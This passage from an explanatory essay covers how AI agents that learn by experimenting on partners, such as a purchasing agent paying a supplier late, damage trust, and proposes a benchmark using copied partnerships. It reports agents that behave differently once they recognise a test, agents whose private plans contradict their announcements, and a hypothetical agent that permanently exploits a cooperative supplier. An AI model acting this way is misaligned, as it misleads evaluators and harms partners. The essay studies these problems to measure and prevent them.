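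Small trials are safer if the agent can undo them, but rolling back software does not undo its effects on the partner. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to bring back the previous version of GPT-4o, and by then some people may already have acted on the model's advice. A late payment with interest is nearly reversible for a supplier with plenty of cash, but not for one that missed its own payroll because of the delay.

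Announcing a change is also weaker than getting permission for it. Anthropic explained the lower default effort in a message inside Claude Code, and users could switch back at any time, but most kept the new default even after the company made the setting more visible. An opt-in trial avoids this problem because users take part only if they choose to. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to invite interested users to try some models before release. Volunteers probably like novelty more than other users, so the company would learn less about how the rest will react.

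A limit on trials per partner works well for a vendor whose agent deals with thousands of suppliers. The vendor needs about 385 trials to estimate the suppliers' retaliation rate to within 5 percentage points, and it can run each trial on a different supplier. But this estimate describes suppliers in general. A company with one supplier and a limit of one trial a year would need ten years to collect ten observations, and the supplier might change in that time.

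The limit also has to cover everyone's experiments combined. If the agent, the company and the vendor can each run one trial a year, the supplier may face three. Limiting the number of trials doesn't limit their size, so the parties may also want to cap the supplier's total loss, as in conservative exploration.

### Stopping when the results are good enough

An agent can also stop searching once it is doing well. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017; published in *Nature Communications* in 2018) reports tests of one such learning algorithm, S# ("S sharp"), with human partners.

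1. It uses the description of the game to construct a set of strategies.
2. It keeps those that could meet its aspiration level, which is the average payoff it believes it can achieve.
3. From these it picks a strategy, preferably one that fits what its partner last proposed.
4. It follows the strategy for several rounds, updates its aspiration level from the payoffs it received, and repeats the process from step 2.

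Unlike an epsilon-greedy learner, S# rarely left cooperation once both players had cooperated for two rounds in a row.

Across three studies, 220 people played 472 games. The last study used three games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and its 66 participants were not told whether their partner was a person or S#. Without messages, pairs often failed to cooperate, whether they were two people or a person and S#. Messages chosen from a fixed list doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both kinds of pair.

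Two copies of S# did considerably better than two people. Many people abandoned an established pattern of cooperation, which nearly always lowered their own payoff. Some also broke their promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done almost as well as pairs of S# if they had kept cooperating and kept their promises.

The people who left may have been trying to exploit their partners rather than learn about them, so their losses are only indirect evidence about probes. S# also owed some of its success to its messages and the strategies it could choose from. But more conventional learners that chose from the same strategies in other ways did well with far fewer combinations of game and partner, which is reasonable evidence that the rule for choosing and keeping strategies matters in itself.

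A purchasing agent with a fixed aspiration of 2.8 points a month would be satisfied with the 3 it gets by paying on time. If the supplier's service declined and the agent's payoff fell to 2.5, it would start searching again. But if new owners took over the supplier and were willing to accept better terms, the agent would not find out unless it occasionally proposed them.

An agent can also do some of its searching before the partner sees anything. Anthropic lets developers write a standard for an agent's work. A separate grader checks each attempt against it, and the agent revises until the work meets the standard. In the company's tests, this raised the success rate by up to 10 points. The approach suits reports and draft contracts, which an agent can revise in private, but not payments, because their value depends on how the supplier responds.

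### Agreeing in advance about change

A learning agent can't describe its next update in advance, but it can warn its partner that its behaviour will change. Gibbons, Grieder and colleagues (2021), in *Building an Equilibrium*, studied which kinds of agreement help partners cope when they know a change is coming but not what it will be. They put 242 people into fixed buyer-seller pairs. In each round the seller chose a quality from 0 to 10, and the buyer chose a price at the same time. The highest quality cost the seller 40 points and was worth 100 to the buyer.

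The pairs knew that the game would change after five rounds, but not how. Before they started, they had 15 minutes to chat and write down an agreement, which nobody would enforce. After the change, every level of quality was worth twice as much to the buyer. In some rounds the buyer could also get the highest quality elsewhere for 40 points, and a seller whose buyer did so still bore the cost of production but received no payment.

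The researchers distinguished agreements that contained only a rule setting a specific quality and price, such as "quality 10 for 70 points", from agreements that also stated a general principle, such as "we share the profit equally". At first, the quality-10 rule would give each side 30 points. After the change, it would give the buyer 130 and the seller still only 30, and the buyer could get 160 by taking the outside offer.

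Of the 60 pairs that received no advice, 41 agreed only on a rule and 18 stated both a principle and a rule. The two groups had earned about the same before the change, but afterward the pairs with principles averaged 1,752 points and those with only a rule averaged 1,348. In the pairs with principles, both partners more often did what they thought their agreement required in the new situation, but they were not reliably better at agreeing on what it required.

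Gibbons and colleagues then tested whether advising the other 61 pairs to think about general principles would improve results. Of these pairs, 85% stated a principle, compared with 30% of the pairs without advice, but the advice hardly increased their earnings. More sellers offered the highest quality straight after the change, but some buyers paid less than the sellers expected. Among the advised pairs that started the new phase at the highest quality, average quality over the rest of the game was 9.4 if the first price met the seller's expectations, and 6.6 if it did not. People who think of a principle unprompted may be better partners, or may think of better principles.

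The pairs found it easier to agree on quality, where both gained from a larger total, than on price, where one side's gain was the other's loss. An agreement between the purchasing agent and its supplier should therefore set the interest rate on a delayed payment and specify how the two firms will divide any savings, rather than only promise that experiments will be fair. It could also include an example, such as a worked calculation for one late invoice.

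The change in the experiment came from outside and surprised both partners equally. An update to the purchasing agent comes from the buyer's side, so the supplier has more reason to suspect that it favours the buyer. Promising to tell the supplier about each update would help. OpenAI made a similar promise to ChatGPT's users after the GPT-4o episode, covering even subtle changes.

### Who can give permission

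An agent's user is the person it serves, its operator is the company that deploys it, and a third-party partner is anyone else it deals with on their behalf. For the purchasing agent, the user might be the factory manager who needs the packaging, the operator is the company, and the third party is the supplier.

The company, the manager and the supplier can have very different interests in an experiment. The company gains if it can hold on to its cash for longer. The manager gains little from this, and may run out of boxes if the supplier retaliates. The supplier loses the use of its money and gets nothing in return unless the experiment leads to better terms for both. A vendor with many customers can also benefit, because it can use what it learns from one customer to improve the product for the rest.

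Users and operators can accept a loss only on their own behalf. For example, a finance director who authorises a late payment accepts the risk for the company, but the supplier hasn't agreed to it. Anyone who would bear a significant loss therefore has to give their own permission.

Firms don't need permission to bargain hard or buy elsewhere, even though these moves often impose losses on a supplier. The supplier expects such moves and can plan for them, so they are not probes.

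### Three cases

Suppose a personal assistant has managed a user's calendar for a year and always asks before accepting an invitation. It suspects that she would like it to handle routine invitations without asking. She has approved 194 of its last 200 requests, which could mean that she agrees with the assistant or that she has stopped reading the requests. If the assistant accepted a meeting without asking and waited for a complaint, her silence would be just as ambiguous, and she might discover the meeting too late.

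The assistant should ask her once, by proposing a short plan. For two weeks it would accept internal meetings of up to an hour, send her a list every evening, and return to the old arrangement whenever she wanted. Asking first means the assistant won't see how she reacts to a surprise, but it has no good reason to know that. Colleagues may have a few meetings cancelled, so the plan should exclude clients, for whom a cancellation matters more. If the assistant's vendor also wants to compare evening lists with weekly ones across thousands of users, that requires separate permission, because her agreement covers a trial for her own benefit.

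The purchasing agent can find out whether its supplier would accept payment a month later in return for larger orders by proposing those terms. If neither firm is sure how the terms would work out, they can try them for a month. Suppose good terms would raise each side's payoff from 3 to 3.5 a month from then on, and bad terms would lower it to 2.5 for the trial month. At a discount factor of 0.95, the pair gains 20 points or loses 1, so the trial is worthwhile if the chance of good terms is above about 5%. The threshold for an unannounced late payment was 11% with a tit-for-tat supplier and 50% when there was a one-in-ten chance that the supplier played grim trigger. An agreed trial has a lower threshold mainly because the supplier has no reason to retaliate.

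If the supplier refuses, paying late anyway to find out whether the refusal was sincere would be worse than an ordinary probe, because the supplier has explicitly rejected late payment. The agent can instead improve its offer, look for another supplier or accept the current terms. It should also consult the factory manager before any trial, since a month of confusion over orders could stop production.

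In the last case, two companies share a computing cluster, and each has a software agent that schedules its jobs. For months, one agent has used the cluster at night and the other during the day. The night agent could find out whether it can also use idle daytime hours. Asking takes almost no human attention here, and the agents can test a new schedule on old records of demand before they try it on real jobs. If the trial goes badly, the cluster's software can return the hours within seconds. An unannounced probe would be hard to justify when the alternatives are this easy.

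The experiments with private plans showed that some language models treat announcements as binding and others don't, so the cluster's software should enforce the terms of a trial. Both logs should also label the trial as an agreed experiment, so that neither agent later mistakes it for a defection.

The agents should also take turns. If each experiments independently in 10% of hours, one in ten of each agent's trials will coincide with a trial by the other, and neither will know which change caused the result. The two companies have to approve the arrangement because their employees and customers would wait longer for their jobs. An agent only has authority to accept delays to its own schedule, not to that of a researcher with a deadline the next morning.

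## How to test whether an agent's exploration damages its partnerships

A vendor can't use existing benchmarks to find out whether its purchasing agent's experiments drive suppliers away. Benchmarks for continual learning measure how much an agent improves at its tasks, but they don't include partners who can lose trust in the agent or leave.

### What current benchmarks measure

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, contains 120 tasks, each made up of five professional assignments. An agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. The benchmark's team tested 17 combinations of model and surrounding software. The best, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42% of the 600 assignments with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt after a failure, it passed 48%, and it completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

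An evaluation agent grades the finished files and the state of 19 simulated applications against 16,125 criteria. Some of the work involves other people, such as arranging meetings around their availability and preferences, but no part of the score depends on how those people react to the agent. An agent could therefore annoy them in the first assignment without losing points in the fifth.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the second study from that month, gave Gemini 3.6 Flash four streams of tasks in which the topic, the correct procedure or the whole environment changed. It compared three methods that learn without changing the model's weights. ReasoningBank stores lessons and retrieves the closest match, GEPA rewrites part of the prompt, and Meta-Harness can also edit memory, skills and control code. The table shows averages over the four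 streams, in percentage points of task success.

| Method | Gain on a group of tasks just after training on it | Loss from interference and forgetting | Net gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

In one stream, the agent first needed to ask the user for missing details, and later met tasks where such questions were unnecessary and counted against it. With GEPA, the first stage raised the share of cases in which the agent asked for missing details from about 5% to 30%. After the second stage, the share fell to 11%, although the details were still missing. With Meta-Harness, in another stream, it fell from 61% to 9%. A user who had come to rely on those questions would find the agent guessing instead. The study scores each task as a success or a failure, so it counts wrong guesses as failures but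 doesn't measure what the user thinks of them.

The order of an agent's experience matters too. In a preliminary test reported in *PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four agents did the same 50 tasks in two different orders, and one of them dropped from first place to fourth. The main benchmark repeats a single task to measure whether the work in between has helped or harmed. When sequences differed only in whether each batch of work was helpful, the most recent batch had the most influence. A test of partnerships therefore has to control what happened before the late payment as well as the payment itself.

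A benchmark can include other players without measuring whether an agent's exploration damages its partnerships. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) includes poker among its six tasks, but treats opponents' strategies as hidden structure for the agent to discover and use. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) comes closer, with repeated negotiations in which trust formed in one game carries over to the next. It measures how much agreement an agent loses by making poor use of its trust in others. Neither paper measures how much trust others lose in the agent, which is what a test of the purchasing agent needs.

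### Measuring trust by what a partner pays to check

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) offers a way to measure this damage without asking the partner for its opinion. Four agents, three running on the model under test and one following a script, must work out a four-part password to escape from a room. An agent can spend a coin to check a teammate's part of the password. If it skips the check and submits a wrong password, it dies, so skipping a check is a bet that the teammate is right. To separate trust from ordinary caution, Chen compared each model with a version that remembered nothing from earlier games.

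The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Scripted teammate always right | Teammate wrong once, in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Chen also had the teammate fail twice after three reliable games, which is closer to the purchasing agent's situation. Claude Opus increased its checks from 1.3 to 2.5 a game. Towards the end of the run, it aimed 39% of its checks at the culprit, compared with 55% when both failures had come at the start, so the good record seems to have reduced its suspicion. For GPT-5.1, the good record raised this share (92%, compared with 82%). Two failures close together also left more suspicion than two far apart, at least in the Claude models.

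There were only ten runs per failure pattern, and the teammate's failures looked like mistakes rather than choices. But the measure would transfer well. Testers could count a supplier's credit checks, calls to confirm orders and requests for advance payment, which would reveal guarded cooperation that the payoffs don't show.

### A proposed test

The test described here is a proposal that combines Chen's measure, the matched histories of Yang and colleagues, and a comparison that several teams recommend between an agent that has kept its experience and the same agent without it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests this comparison to isolate what memory contributes, and *Continual Learning Exam* says that its own two trials do not provide such a comparison.

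1. Establish cooperation. The agent deals with a partner until both have cooperated for twelve rounds in a row. The testers record how many pairs never get that far, since the rest may be unusually friendly.
2. Copy the whole partnership. This includes the agent's weights, memory, skills and instructions, the partner's memory, and any open orders and unpaid invoices.
3. Let the copies continue separately. One explores as it would in deployment, while another keeps to its settled policy, including its usual response to retaliation.
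4. Compare the copies on both sides' payoffs, the rate of cooperation, the time to recovery, the number of departures and the partner's spending on precautions.
5. Repeat with other kinds of partner, and finally with people.

Unlike external regret, this comparison lets the partner react. Two more copies would make the result easier to interpret.

| Copy | What the agent does after the split |
|---|---|
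| Settled | Keeps to its policy, without exploring or updating |
| Exploring | Explores and learns as it would in deployment |
| Probe only | Pays late once on a set date, then returns to the settled policy without updating |
| Probe and learn | Makes the same late payment, then learns from the response |

Comparing the exploring and settled copies shows whether leaving exploration on helps or harms the partnership overall. But the exploring copy may rarely probe, or may probe in a different month each time, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of one probe. The probe-only copy pays late once, on a fixed date, so comparing it with the settled copy shows how much a single late payment harms the relationship.

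Testers can check their setup before using it on a learning agent, because the losses against scripted partners are already known. In the table, a scripted agent pays late once and then returns to paying on time, except with the grim-trigger supplier, which it keeps paying late. The table uses the usual payoffs and a discount factor of 0.95, and each cost is the sum of both sides' losses.

| Partner | Rule | Relationship cost | Part of it that falls within 12 months | Mutual cooperation returns |
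|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Tit-for-two-tats | 1.00 | 1.00 | After 1 month |
| Retaliatory | Tit-for-tat | 1.95 | 1.95 | After 2 months |
| Unforgiving | Grim trigger | 77.00 | 33.8 | Never |
| Departing | Closes the account after a late payment | 115.00 | 50.2 | Never |

A test that stops after a year would miss more than half of the damage in the last two rows. If a longer test is too expensive, the testers can calculate the later payoffs of partnerships that have not recovered by the end of the test, as long as they say so.

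When the partner is also learning, testers can't know in advance how it will respond to a probe. It may become stricter after the second late payment, or start experimenting itself, so a fall in its cooperation doesn't prove that the agent's probe caused it. Comparison with the settled copy shows how much the partner's cooperation would have changed without the probe. The testers should also fix how many past rounds the partner can see. Liu and colleagues suggest that a very short history makes some models quick to forgive, while a long one slows the return of trust.

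Two of the measures can mislead if testers average them carelessly. Suppose that after a probe, 80 of 100 partnerships recover in two months, ten recover in five months and ten never do. The average recovery time among those that recover is 2.3 months, which makes the damage look mild because it excludes the ten that never recover. Reporting that 80% had recovered by month three and 90% by month twelve is more informative. Average cooperation can also rise after a damaging probe if the least trusting partners leave, so testers have to keep departed partners in the calculation.

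### How many partnerships the test needs

Suppose 95% of partnerships survive the year when the agent keeps to its settled policy, and the testers want to detect a fall to 90%. With separate groups of partnerships, the standard calculation for each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.90)² ≈ 430.

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance (its "power") of detecting a real fall of this size.

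Running partnerships for longer does not make up for having fewer of them, because rounds within a partnership are correlated. If a supplier starts retaliating in round 30, the next 70 rounds mostly repeat the same information. If each partnership has m rounds and the correlation between them is ρ, the number of rounds overstates the amount of evidence by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Twenty partnerships of 100 rounds give 2,000 rounds, but if ρ is 0.5 they provide only about as much evidence as 40 independent observations. For survival they provide only 20 observations, because each partnership has one outcome.

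Copying helps because both copies start from the same history. If the probe causes every extra departure, the partnership will survive only in the settled copy in 5% of pairs. Six such pairs and none of the reverse would be statistically significant at the 5% level, and about 160 pairs give an 80% chance of seeing at least six. In practice, a few partnerships will fail only in the settled copy, because language models and other learners behave partly at random. If the partnership survives only in the settled copy in 7% of pairs and only in the other copy in 2%, the testers need about 280 pairs.

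The test needs many more partnerships if the agent decides when to probe. If only one partnership in five contains a probe, the same damage per probe lowers overall survival from 95% to 94%, and a comparison of separate groups would need about 8,200 partnerships in each group. The probe-only copy avoids this problem.

Small tests can also miss the worst partners. If 3% of partners play grim trigger, as Fudenberg and colleagues estimated for one of their treatments, a sample of 30 has a 40% chance of containing none.

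### Telling a probe from a slip

The exploring copy will sometimes pay late by accident. A tester who counts every late payment as a probe will misjudge both how often the agent explores and how partners respond. Before each action, the agent should therefore write down what it intends to do, why, and how it expects the partner to react. The test software separately records what happened. A late payment counts as a slip if the agent meant to pay on time.

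If the agent meant to pay late, its stated reason is useful but imperfect evidence of why. Chen found that agents that had stopped checking a reliable teammate often cited the teammate's record, which fits their behavior. But in the experiments by Shi and colleagues, an agent's private plan sometimes gave no hint that it would act against its announcement. A model can also give a sensible reason for a move that came from randomness in its choices. Asking for reasons can itself change the behavior, since some of the models in *The Memory Curse* cooperated much less when they had to reason first. Some partnerships should run without the written reasons to see whether this happens.

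If testers can copy the agent, they can restore a copy to its state just before it decided to pay late and run the same decision 100 times. If it pays late in two of the runs, the original late payment was probably random exploration, whereas 90 late payments would suggest that the agent intended to pay late.

Testers can also rerun the decision after truthfully telling the agent that the supplier overlooks a single late payment. If the agent paid late only to learn how the supplier would react, it should now pay on time. The result isn't conclusive, because the agent may take the information as a hint about what the testers want, but it is evidence from the agent's behavior rather than its self-report.

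### Small changes in wording

A simulated partner's cooperation can depend heavily on details unrelated to the agent's behavior. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language-model agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. In one comparison, they gave the agents the same instruction to be strategic and maximize their payoff, written either as a plain paragraph or in a more descriptive format. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98% of the time with the plain paragraph and 23% with the more descriptive format.

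The table shows the largest difference in cooperation, in percentage points, between any two versions of each detail. An asterisk marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Detail | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
| Format of the memory | 6.2 | 2.7* | 13.8* | 1.0* |

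The framings described the same payoffs in neutral, moral or risk-related terms. The memory formats presented the same history as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics. Gemini's 13.8-point difference between memory formats is larger than GPT-5.2's, but it was not distinguishable from chance with 30 runs.

Tests with scripted partners can understate this sensitivity. The persona format that changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points against a copy of itself changed it by an average of 27 points against four fixed scripts. When the model played its copy, each agent's altered choices affected the other's, which increased the difference. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek.

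Giving every copy of a partnership the same wording removes the most obvious confusion, but the choice of wording can still affect the result, because a supplier that cooperates only 23% of the time offers little cooperation for a probe to damage. A team that tested only the first version might report that an agent does a lot of damage to its partnerships, while a team that used the second might struggle to find any established partnerships to test. The testers should therefore repeat the comparison with several persona formats, framings and memory formats, in more than one family of models, and report the range of results. They should also follow Ye and colleagues in matching random seeds across conditions, treating each run as one observation and correcting for multiple comparisons. Four kinds of partner and five outcomes make 20 comparisons, and even if probes had no effect, on average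 one would look significant by chance at the 5% level.

The same team's earlier position paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, argues that stronger claims need more of these checks. A result that only suggests an idea needs few, an explanation of why cooperation breaks down needs more, and real-world advice needs the most. "It is safe to let this agent experiment on suppliers" is real-world advice. The paper also suggests labelling each finding as robust, limited in scope, sensitive to implementation or inconclusive. If an estimate of the damage to partnerships changed from 2 points to 30 with the format of the persona, it would be sensitive to implementation, however many partnerships it came from.

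### Agents that recognise a test

An agent might behave better in the test than with real suppliers if it can tell it is being tested. A prompt full of payoff tables is an obvious sign of a test, but a badly simulated partner can reveal it too. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which grades simulated users separately from the agents they talk to, describes one that gives its phone number before the agent asks for it. The simulated users' most common type of failure hardly shows up in the agent's score.

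If the agent recognises the test and stops probing, the exploring copy will look harmless. The probe-only copy is less vulnerable to this problem because the testers choose when it pays late. But the agent's settled policy could still respond more patiently to retaliation in the test than it would in real use.

The best check is to compare the agent's behavior in the test with its deployment records. Suppose the agent intentionally pays 2% of real invoices late. If it did so at the same rate in the test, and its choices were independent, the chance of seeing no late payments in 500 simulated invoices would be about one in 24,000. That result would therefore be a strong sign that something about the test had changed its behavior. A new agent has no deployment records, so testers can instead run both an abstract game and a realistic version with emails, contracts and invoices, and see whether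 the agent probes more in one than in the other.

### Simulated partners and real people

Simulated customers tend to be easier to deal with than real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language-model simulators bring the same 165 airline and shopping requests to the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded on 63.6% of requests from people and up to 77.8% of those from simulators. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also accused the agent less often and were more likely to change their approach quietly.

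GPT-5.1 gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again than participants did for the same conversations. This gap matters because departures are one of the main outcomes in a test of partnerships. The benchmark's automatic score was no substitute for people's opinions either, since participants thought the agent had succeeded in 71% of the conversations scored as failures.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that changing the model that played the user shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so checking them against human participants from only one background could miss the largest errors.

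Both studies concern single requests, not year-long relationships, and neither shows how a simulated supplier would respond to a deliberately late payment. By contrast, in the games described earlier, GPT-4 never forgave even one defection unless its prompt mentioned mistakes. A simulated partner may therefore be too forgiving in a customer-service conversation and too harsh in a game.

One remedy is to run the simulated partners through an experiment already done with people. At the Harvard laboratory's highest benefit-to-cost ratio, people let a first defection pass 42% of the time without errors and 66% of the time with an error rate of 1/8. A simulated population that lets 95% pass in both cases is too lenient and doesn't respond to noise as people do. The share of unforgiving partners needs the most care, because replacing 1% of lenient partners with grim triggers adds about 0.76 points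 to the average relationship cost. If 15% of real partners were grim triggers, a simulation without any would understate that average by more than 11 points.

Instructing a simulator to be more realistic may not help. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini, some of its habits became more like people's, but it resembled people less overall. They recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then checking a smaller, varied set of cases with people to see whether the ranking of the agents holds.

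Testers can't copy a person, so this last step has to assign people at random either to an agent that keeps to its settled policy or to one that makes a scripted probe. This again requires 430 partnerships in each group. At the Harvard experiment's average payment of $22, 860 participants would cost about $19,000, which a large vendor can easily afford, though a 90-minute session is a poor substitute for a year-long partnership. Participants should agree in advance to deal with a partner that may sometimes let them down, without being told when. The sample also has to allow for people who drop out because the study bores them, since they could be mistaken for partners that the probe drove away.

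### Reporting relationship cost beside learning gain

An agent can get a perfect score for avoiding damage to its partnerships by never exploring. If the simulated suppliers never change and have nothing to offer beyond the current terms, the test won't penalize this. Some suppliers should therefore have something worth discovering. In one *Continual Learning Bench* task, the database's structure changes halfway through, and an agent that relies on old knowledge loses points. Similarly, some suppliers could get new owners in month twelve who would accept later payment in return for larger orders.

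Asawa and colleagues define an agent's learning gain as its reward with accumulated experience minus the same system's reward without it. They divide this by the most the agent could have gained. The best system they tested achieved 25% of the possible improvement. An agent that never explores would miss any improvement that requires exploration.

Relationship cost is the settled copy's payoff minus the probe-only copy's payoff. Learning gain is the probe-and-learn copy's payoff minus the probe-only copy's payoff. Testers should calculate both numbers for each side of the partnership, as in the following table for three purchasing agents.

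| Agent | Cost to agent | Cost to supplier | Agent's gain from learning | Supplier's gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never explores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pays a tit-for-tat supplier late once and discovers better terms for both | 0.85 | 1.10 | +9.03 | +9.03 |
| Pays an unconditional cooperator late once, then exploits it permanently | −2.00 | 3.00 | +36.10 | −54.15 |

The second agent's experiment was worthwhile for both firms because the new terms raised each firm's monthly payoff from 3 points to 3.5. A test that measured only damage to the relationship would rank the second agent below the agent that never explores.

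A benchmark that counted only the agent's own reward would rank the third agent first, by a wide margin. Its single probe did little damage, and most of the harm came from what the agent learned. Relationship cost alone would also miss this harm, because the pair lost only 1 point from the probe itself, less than in the second case. The supplier's loss of 54 points appears only when the testers count how the agent's learning affected its partner.

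Combining the numbers into a single score would hide who gained and who lost. A more useful report would give, for each kind of partner, the loss from one probe, the number of probes per hundred rounds, the share of partnerships that recovered, the share that ended, and how much each side gained from learning. The number of probes matters because an agent whose monthly probes each cause a 2-point loss may do more harm than one that makes a 10-point mistake once in two years.
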